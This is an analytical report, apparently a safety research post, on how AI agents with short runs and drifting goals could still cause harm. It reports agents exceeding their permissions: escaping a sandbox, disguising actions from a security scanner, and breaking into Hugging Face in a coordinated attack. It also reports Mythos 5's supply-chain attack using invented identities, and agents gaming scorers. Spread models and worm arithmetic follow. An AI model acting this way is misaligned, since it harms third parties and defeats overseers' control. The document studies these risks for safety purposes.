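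An agent that loses its goal may abandon a harmful task partway through. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to collect a fixed number of valid items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only 3 of 9 in each condition when asked for 100 items. An agent that set out to copy 100 confidential files might also stop early. Stopping early would prevent a harm that requires finishing the task, such as deleting every copy of an archive, but an agent that stopped after copying 60 files would still have leaked those 60.

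An agent is also more likely to lose a harmful goal it formed by itself if that goal exists only in its reasoning. When Salle and colleagues removed past reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's did not fall. For some models, then, past reasoning contains information the work depends on. A harmful plan is more likely to last if the agent has saved notes about it, or if it is part of the assigned task, because summaries preserve the task best.

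Compaction can also make an agent less responsive to correction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that summarising can weaken an agent's commitment to its next action, and that recent messages that should change its course have a weaker or distorted effect once they are summarised. Weaker commitment might stall a harmful plan, but a weakened or distorted correction might let an agent return to a plan that its user had just rejected.

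Drift leads to harm when an agent keeps pursuing its task but loses the limits on it, as happened with Yue's inbox. Chen's results suggest that this is less likely for the worst actions. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Agents still deleted data from a simulated live database in 3 of 21 sessions after losing the rule against it. PocketOS temporarily lost its data through this kind of mistake.

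Rules lost in compaction are fairly easy to restore. Chen had the harness copy the rule back word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. However, Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation, and that agents more resistant to drift might also be harder to correct.

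## Can an ordinary assigned task supply the steady goal?

In the compaction experiments, agents retained their assigned task better than the conditions attached to it. Premise 3 requires a goal that lasts for a whole run. A harmless task assigned by someone else can supply that goal if finishing it gives the agent enough reason to do harm along the way.

### From a harmless task to a harmful step

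Suppose a company asks an agent one evening to have a sales report working by morning. The agent sees the request at every step, because the harness keeps it in the context or a summary repeats it. Each failed attempt also shows that the job is unfinished. The report needs figures from a server that the agent has no right to read, and nobody is awake to grant access, so the agent uses a password it finds in an old file. It then deletes an archive when the disk fills up, switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting the work, and has the report working by morning.

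The agent's only goal all night was to produce a working report, and all the harm came from how it got past the obstacles. If the server had been open and the disk half empty, the same agent with the same goal would have done no damage. The outcome depends on which obstacles the agent meets, which ways around them it can find, and how much weight it gives to respecting a limit compared with finishing the task.

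Scheming leads to harm by a different path:

| Step | Scheming | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | an accident of training | a user or operator |
| How the goal lasts | in the weights, through training and across runs | in the context, for as long as the task does |
| Behaviour in tests | good, to protect the hidden aim | the same as elsewhere, unless the agent treats a test differently |
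| What sets off the harm | a good chance of success | an obstacle to the task |
| Concealment | from the start, towards the developers | only where discovery would block the task |
| After success | the agent uses the power it gained | the agent stops |

The agent with the sales report needs none of Carlsmith's three prerequisites for scheming.

It also has no aim to protect, so it has no reason to behave better during tests. Its misbehaviour should show up there, and developers can then train against it. OpenAI and AISI found the best-documented cases of 2026 in tests. This advantage shrinks when the tests are shorter than the jobs, or when an agent behaves differently because it recognises a test.

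An assigned task can also give separate runs the same goal, even if the agent has no consistent goal of its own. In the earlier example of the payment software, Tuesday's agent reported the hidden account that Monday's agent had created, because it had no record of Monday's plan. But if the company had given both agents the same task, and Monday's agent had created the account to get past an obstacle, Tuesday's agent would have had the same reason to use the account when it met that obstacle.

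### OpenAI's long-running model

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post of 20 July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it worked, should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result.

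Earlier models had apparently picked up the same unwanted goal, but they were less persistent and gave up on publishing when they found no way out. The long-running model could hold the goal for an hour and had the skill to act on it. It took the goal from a document that came with the task, not from the person who assigned the work, so a user can supply a harmful subgoal without writing or even reading it.

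The harm was slight, but it was irreversible by the definition used here, because other contestants saw the submission before OpenAI closed it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its assigned problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the test. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and tried again. Its reasoning said it was doing this to get around the scanner, and it also told the user, which a schemer would not have done. A user reading along could have stopped the run, but people give agents long jobs so that they don't have to watch them.

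OpenAI paused access to the model. It then built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions, and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it also trained them to remember, which produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI gave no figures for this improvement. After replaying some of the old cases with the new safeguards, it restored limited internal access, and in the first several weeks it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

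Better memory can fix only part of the problem. Forgetting may explain why the model published its result despite the instruction to use Slack, since a model that had forgotten the instruction would have done the same as one that ignored it. Forgetting can't explain the scanner case, because the model described the limit while getting around it. Training a model to remember instructions should also make it hold on to its task more firmly. That is good if it remembers the limits too, but in a run where the model cares more about finishing than about the limits, it makes the goal steadier.

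### AISI's 122 runs

Agents in a British government test did far more serious things in the same month. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people and models practise attacks, and ran seven models on them 122 times. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models took part, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI also gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do there. It had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from hacking.

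According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install so that it reaches the real target through them. The agent chose a public open-source project, researched the volunteers who maintain it, and submitted malicious code. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the submission. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused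 the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

This looks more like scheming than anything that happened at OpenAI. The agent lied, kept up the lie when people questioned it, and planned for being found out. But it lied to the people who stood between it and the flag. AISI concludes that the agent did all this "to complete the task it had been set" and that deception emerged as a by-product.

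GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public, and it made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet. Neither action worked or was necessary for the task.

The runs influenced one another, so the 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) isn't the chance that a fresh run of Mythos 5 would do something similar. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. An agent also left public messages that offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

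AISI lists several causes besides persistence. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed within the rules. In other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the rules. AISI had not told agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

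Milder versions of this behaviour are common in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, a week before the incident came to light, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defined cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

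An agent that mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise would be making a factual error, which a warning should correct. Claude models made this kind of error when they broke into real organisations during Anthropic's own tests, after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access.

*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how AISI tested this explanation for Mythos 5 in October. Researchers gave the model a standard compaction summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that the attack would do harm, then carried it out.

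In its private reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Random errors would go both ways, so AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning the model reached whichever conclusion let it continue. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable models from the same company.

The experiment also shows that a summary can be enough to carry a goal through compaction. After losing its original context, the model resumed a campaign against a stranger from a summary alone. In the earlier cases of Summer Yue's inbox and Chen's company rules, agents did harm mostly because a summary had dropped a limit. Here the researchers had put the relevant fact into the summary themselves and the model went ahead anyway, so copying a lost rule back into the context would not have helped.

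Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. At 83%, five separate runs from that point would all begin the attack about 39% of the time. The earlier calculation assumed that a run takes up a harmful goal once in a thousand times, so five independent runs would almost never all do so. The replays match so often because they share a task, a history of failure and a model. But they began after that history was in place, so the 83% figure doesn't show how often a new run would get that far.

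### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September, a month before it reported on why Mythos 5 kept going, AISI published a separate study of GPT-6 Astra. It had tested the model before OpenAI released it, in a full simulation with no live internet and, again, with the hacking filters off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that, after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, the model proposed an attack on targets outside its assignment. In the runs that went furthest, it invented developers, built up trust with harmless contributions, and persuaded a simulated reviewer to accept malicious code.

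According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 went through fewer tests, so its zero is weaker evidence. When AISI reworded the task to make clear that anything outside a list of local systems was off limits, Astra attacked less reliably but still completed some attacks. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

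Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, but an agent working overnight for a company would often get no better answer, so asking only protects people if a person is there to reply.

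AISI names simulation awareness as the main limit on these results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It may have taken more liberties if it thought nobody could be hurt, or fewer if it thought it was being tested.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra were more favourable. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Socket, a software security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings. Both sets of results can be right, because an office task usually has a permitted way to finish, so the model seldom has to choose between completing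 the task and staying within its limits, whereas AISI's simulation began after the permitted attempts had failed. This difference is a reason to expect harm of this kind to be rare in ordinary work and concentrated in runs that get stuck. OpenAI later scrapped the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation.

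### What the models want

People who study these models disagree about whether they have goals beyond the assigned task. On one view, a model tries to complete each instruction and cares very little about anything else. The evidence for this view is mostly that models don't do certain things. A model that liked completing tasks would want more of them, so it might seek new assignments or try to stay where people give them out. Models generally don't do this, and developers have little reason to change that, since people want tools that do what they ask.

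However, researchers who tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for scheming conclude that neither instruction-following nor confusion fully explains the results. They ran ablations, removing or changing one feature of a scenario at a time to see whether the behaviour survived. They argue that the explanation has to include preferences about what happens after the episode, and they expect such preferences to grow as developers train models on work that lasts for weeks.

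An ablation can rule out the explanations it tests, so these results are a real problem for the view that instructions alone explain the behavior. They are weaker evidence for a lasting goal, because a preference that appears in one artificial scenario may differ in another, and o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models. The most convincing test would show a model knowingly giving up reward in the current episode for something later, in many unrelated settings.

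AISI's incident doesn't settle the question. The agent that wrote the messages was helping other agents with the same challenge, so it might have cared about something beyond its own run. But AISI was running several agents at once, and a partner could have helped it find its own flag. Astra's requests for permission fit the instruction view better, since a model with a hidden aim would have little reason to draw attention to its plan.

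The argument about single runs holds whether models care only about instructions or also have preferences that outlast the episode. Models that care only about instructions fit it because they would pursue an assigned task steadily and drop it at the end. Preferences that outlast the episode would add the risk from scheming.

### How much harm a task can lead to

It seems natural that the damage should stay in proportion to the task. An agent that wants a sales report has no use for a war. A simple model shows when this holds. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden route whenever the gain to its task outweighs the harm it expects to do. It then accepts any harm H smaller than

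H* = (f − a) × V / (w × r)

where f is its chance of finishing by the forbidden route, a its chance by permitted means, V how much it cares about finishing, w the weight it gives to harm, and r the probability it assigns to the harm being real. Language models don't do this arithmetic, but it separates the causes. With V = 10 and w = 1, in arbitrary units:

| Situation | f | a | r | Largest harm accepted |
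|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted route works nearly as well | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| No permitted route seems to exist | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| The same, and the agent is 99% sure that nothing is real | 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 700 |

The task is equally important in all three rows, and the agent cares equally about harm. Damage stays in proportion to the task only while the agent has a permitted route and judges correctly what is real. AISI's faulty prompts removed the permitted route in some runs, and Mythos 5 kept concluding in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. Telling the model that the target was a real person should have raised r and reduced the attacks. The attacks didn't decrease, so either the model didn't believe the summary or w was close to zero. When asked, the model often acknowledged the harm, which suggests a low w, though a model's answers may not reflect what drives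 its actions.

The harm then depends on what the agent can reach. The flag in AISI's test was worth nothing outside the exercise. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, the damage would have depended on how many people installed the software, as it did with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case, in which a catastrophe is one of the available means. It gave 12 models tasks such as resisting an invasion or developing a treatment for a pandemic. For up to 30 rounds, the agent chose from a short list of actions, exactly one of which was catastrophic. It had authority to act but could ask a superior for permission, which was always refused. A second model reported how events developed, and each action had a 75% chance of turning out badly.

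Most of the models took the catastrophic action in some simulations, at rates from 13% to 99%, and 71.8% of those choices came within the first 10 rounds. Some models asked for permission, were denied it, and acted anyway. Models built for long step-by-step reasoning had unusually high rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios, so the task alone doesn't make every model take the action.

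Some of these rates are less alarming than they look, because an agent choosing at random among the 13 actions in the war scenarios would take the catastrophic one within 30 rounds about 91% of the time. But the models explained each choice, and Xu and colleagues conclude that those that disobeyed did so through deliberate reasoning, not because they couldn't follow instructions. The researchers also built the scenarios so that the agent could not fully achieve its task without neglecting harm. The study is therefore evidence that an assigned task can motivate a catastrophic act when the task is grave and the means are available, but not that an agent asked for a sales report would seek out such means.

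Lasting loss of human control is harder to reach through a task that ends. People would keep trying to regain control, so the agent would have to keep resisting them after finishing its task, and an agent that has found its flag has no further use for its false identities. But a task such as keeping a service running has no end, so throughout the run the agent has a reason to resist anyone who would shut it down. The speedrun, the cyber ranges and the Astra simulation all had a finishing point, so they are poor guides to what an agent would do with a task that has none.

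## Can many instances on one task replace consistency over time?

An assigned task can keep one agent working toward a goal throughout its run, but some harms take more work than one agent can do in a run. Many instances working at the same time might still cause them. The instances have the same weights, so they tend to react to a problem in the same way. They can also be given the same task and read one another's messages. Because their runs overlap, the goal doesn't have to persist into a later run.

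By the definitions in the first section, though, a hundred instances that all took up the same harmful goal without being told to would be consistent across runs, even if they ran at the same time. Parallel work removes the need for that consistency only when the goal comes from something in the instances' contexts, such as a shared task or a message. One instance may be enough to supply the message, but the others would then have to go along with it. If one run in a thousand takes up a harmful goal by itself, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one such run is about 10% in 100 independent runs and about 70% in 1,200.

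### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Suppose a harm takes 200 hours of agent work, made up of pieces that can happen in any order, such as searching thousands of servers for copies of an archive. One agent needs 200 hours, and 100 agents need two. Now suppose that the plan also includes S hours of work in which each step depends on the one before. If P is the separable work, N agents need

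T = S + P / N

hours. With P at 200 and S at 10, the times are:

| Agents | Separable work only | With 10 more hours that nobody can split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | 210 hours |
| 10 | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 10.2 hours |

However many agents join, the 200-hour job takes more than ten hours because ten hours of it can't be split. That part also sets the time horizon the agents need. No agent has to manage a 200-hour task, but one has to get through the ten-hour stretch or hand it over partway with good notes. People watching the system would have half a day to notice 100 agents, compared with almost nine days for a single agent.

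Splitting the work also makes goal drift less of an obstacle. If an agent has an even chance of losing its goal in every 20 hours of work, it would keep the goal for 200 hours only 0.1% of the time. If 100 agents work two hours each, the chance that they all keep the goal is also 0.1%, because the total hours are the same. But each agent has a 93% chance of finishing its piece, so about seven pieces would be left over, and other agents could redo them in another two hours. For the ten-hour stretch, one agent would keep the goal 71% of the time, and at least one of three agents trying it separately would keep it about 97% of the time. The 97% figure assumes that the three agents fail independently, which copies of one model often don't.

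The formula leaves out coordination. The agents have to divide the work, pass on results and avoid undoing each other's changes, which takes time that one agent working alone would save.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the roughly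 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

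Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents could read text it left in a shared service for downloading software, so it asked them for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

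Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so they organised several large projects to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs there would show how the scorer worked.

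| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The main message board begins |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials that it found in public |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
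| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |

Press accounts give different starting dates because they count from different events. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, which fits 11 and 12 July. Dubach, on a personal website, relays Hugging Face's timeline, which puts the first recovered action on 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July. OpenAI had warning signs earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May, and on 27 June OpenAI's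 staff traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym but let the run continue.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but it was never merged. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but agents also copied some private data into public datasets, and the company can't take back any that an outsider downloaded.

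### Why they joined

Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to pass the test. Platformer later treated an investigation by Wijk and colleagues as correcting this account. The investigation examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for around 30%. This split is rough because an AI model assigned the labels and the investigators didn't have time to check them. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

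Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test, and 25 of the 100 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them the work. Neither motive requires a goal that outlasts the test. Redwood Research argues that coordination like this could enable a later AI takeover even if models remain mostly myopic, pursuing little beyond their current work.

The group could also do things that a longer run would not have allowed. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer at work. Some agents left behind small programs to report to the board after submission, and one of these revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

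The attack was partly sequential, because agents could not use a way in until one of them had found it. It took about 19 hours to get from the credentials to the first disclosure of internal data, another 11 and a half to the first command, and almost 33 more to the download of the source code. The agents could have finished in less than these 63 hours, since they were also working on other projects, but having hundreds of them did not cut the time to minutes. Once one agent had found a method, many used it to download private datasets in parallel.

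The group also continued the attack after losing its leaders. All eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues describe the attack as winding down from then on. But OpenAI dates the download of the source code and a large theft of credentials to the following 24 hours. The remaining agents could apparently use access that others had gained, even without the coordinators.

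Some agents had budgets that let them work for days, so this was not a case of short runs replacing long ones. But about ten hours after the board began, its founder sent a file of findings to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took on its assignments passed parts of them to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

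### Training, task or messages?

OpenAI found signs that training had prepared the research model for this behaviour. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but in rare cases they also learned during training to use improvised channels. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common. Some agents were also rewarded after probing systems outside their task, which reinforced the probing.

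The agents' behavior after OpenAI erased an earlier message board also points to training. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared service, which deleted all the messages. Two days later, agents had built new boards in the replacement. The founder of the main one hadn't seen the others, so it couldn't have got the idea from a message. The idea could have come from its weights or from its circumstances, since it had an impossible task and access to the same kind of service.

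Agents' use of the board also depended on the task. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved, though these make up only 22% of the test. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, but most of the tens of thousands of agents never did.

Messages seem to have determined when agents attacked. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and participation then rose to over 90%. Messages weren't the only reason the agents chose Hugging Face, because agents in unrelated training runs had already used leaked Hugging Face accounts in May to look for a missing file. The board gave the other agents a working method and evidence that many of their peers were using it.

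So the most likely explanation is that training made the agents ready to cooperate, the task gave them a reason to cheat, and the messages turned hundreds of separate attempts into one project. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026) goes further and sees a swarm whose members could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The agents did change their immediate aims, and some gave up their own chances to help others. But almost all of the 100 that Wijk and colleagues examined were still seeking information that could help them pass the test, so there is less evidence that their underlying goal changed.

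This evidence is observational. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, or put agents with solvable tasks among the frustrated ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, but that was outside the independent investigation's scope, so all the evidence about training comes from OpenAI.

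In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the harness and system prompt that its customers use, instead of the plainer prompts it uses for research tests, and measured how often they compromised systems outside their ExploitGym task. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that instructions in the context can suppress much of the behavior that training encourages.

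### The 500 that did not join

Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but that doesn't show they objected to it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and were still active, over 90% joined, which leaves at most about 50 that did not. The other 450 or so must have stopped before the attack, arrived after it began, or spent too little time on the board to be in this group. Many of the early agents had small budgets and used them up on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues do not say what the rest did.

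There were a few objections. One agent called uploading harmful datasets malicious and did not take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent complied.

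Most agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". If agents treat other agents' participation as permission, adding more agents can weaken objections, even though it also adds potential objectors.

A larger group should be easier to expose, because any member could alert a person. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is about six in a million. At 0.1% each, it is about 30%. No agent alerted a person, and only three to six considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no easy way to do it, and a few took their concerns to the board instead. If the agents had been independent, the lack of any report from all 1,200 would suggest a reporting rate below about 0.25%. But they shared weights and read each other's messages, so the true rate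 is harder to estimate. The rate might be higher if developers gave agents a simple way to report problems and trained them to use it.

### Rewards for separate tasks

ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, which could have set the agents against each other. An agent that spent its budget helping others would have less left for its own task. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless noticed no free-riding, and most agents shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task. Some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs.

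The agents that made those sacrifices often had little to lose. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise the chance of success for 300 others by one percentage point each. An agent that values each of the others' success at a fraction w of its own gains 300 × 0.01 × w, or 3w, and loses its own remaining chance of success, a, so it should volunteer if 3w is greater than a. If w is 5%, the threshold is 15%, so an agent with a 2% chance left would volunteer and one with a 60% chance would not.

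The agents' behaviour roughly fits this. The agent that invented the reporting programs removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another agent promised to run a dangerous experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours, but gave up the delay when a peer pressed it to keep its word. A third hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

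A group would have less of this conflict if the operator rewarded it for a joint result. If the operator rewarded each subtask separately, instances with good prospects would have the most reason to hold back, and a plan might need exactly those instances. The incident can't show how such a group would behave, because so many of the instances involved believed they had little to lose.

Cooperation also failed for ordinary reasons. Agents asked each other to hold off from shared systems, but others ignored or missed the requests. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before taking it. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Early experiments with tampering crashed several agents' runs. The group never found a general way to fool the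 scorer it imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them from their aim.

A large group of agents is also easy to notice. Late on 4 July, before the attack, heavy traffic from agents crashed the shared service. When OpenAI's staff investigated the next day, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had allowed this and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

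## Can a short run start harm that spreads after it ends?

The attack on Hugging Face continued only while agents were working on it. Other harms can continue after every agent has stopped, because something the run left behind spreads them. It might be information that other people copy, such as a stolen file or a published method, or software that copies itself between computers. It might also be a message, or a copy of the agent, that sets further agents to work. In each case, the run and the agent's goal have to last only until it is released.

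How harm spreads after a run ends depends on what the agent released. Self-copying software spreads without anyone's help, while information spreads only as far as people want it. A message to other agents must persuade each new reader, so its spread depends on goal-directed work that the first agent no longer controls.

### The arithmetic of spread

If the number of affected computers doubles every d minutes, x0 computers become

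x0 × 2^(t/d)

after t minutes. Ten doublings multiply the number by about 1,000, and twenty by about a million.

The number grows like this only if each case causes more than one further case on average. Call that average R. Suppose that 15 computers run a harmful program and that R is 0.8. The 15 cause 12 more cases, the 12 cause 9.6 on average, and each later round is again 0.8 times the size of the one before. The rounds add up to

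x0 / (1 − R) = 15 / 0.2 = 75

The total rises steeply as R approaches 1. The outbreak ends at 25 computers when R is 0.4, at 150 when it is 0.9, and at 1,500 when it is 0.99. Above 1 the formula no longer applies, because each round is larger than the last. At 1.2, the twentieth round alone would add about 575 computers. Growth then stops only when repairs or a shortage of targets bring R below 1. Repairs give each affected computer less time to affect others, and as targets run out, more attempts reach computers that are already affected.

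R is the average number of new cases each case causes, so an outbreak with R above 1 can still end early if the first few cases happen to cause no others.

### SQL Slammer

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening it. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer, or Sapphire, spread among computers running Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated its speed from traffic reaching parts of the internet they monitored. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute.

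At that rate, one machine becomes 75,000 after 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes 18 seconds. The real worm took up to ten minutes to infect more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because copies competed for the same network connections and more and more of their attempts reached machines that were already infected or immune. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum.

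After one minute, about 133 machines would have been infected. Switching off the original machine then would have delayed the worm by about a tenth of a second. The point of no return therefore came within seconds of the worm's release, and nobody has found where it was released.

Network staff reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concludes that this relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Microsoft had published a fix the previous year, and machines with the fix were not vulnerable.

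The Slammer worm had no goal to lose track of. It was 376 bytes long and repeated one short routine, and it spread despite its author's mistakes in the code that chose targets. It carried nothing destructive, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and disabled some cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre. This disruption was serious but mostly reversible. If the worm had instead erased every machine it reached, and one victim in 20 had no usable backup, the single action of releasing it would have permanently destroyed the data of about 3,700 victims.

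### Information that others copy

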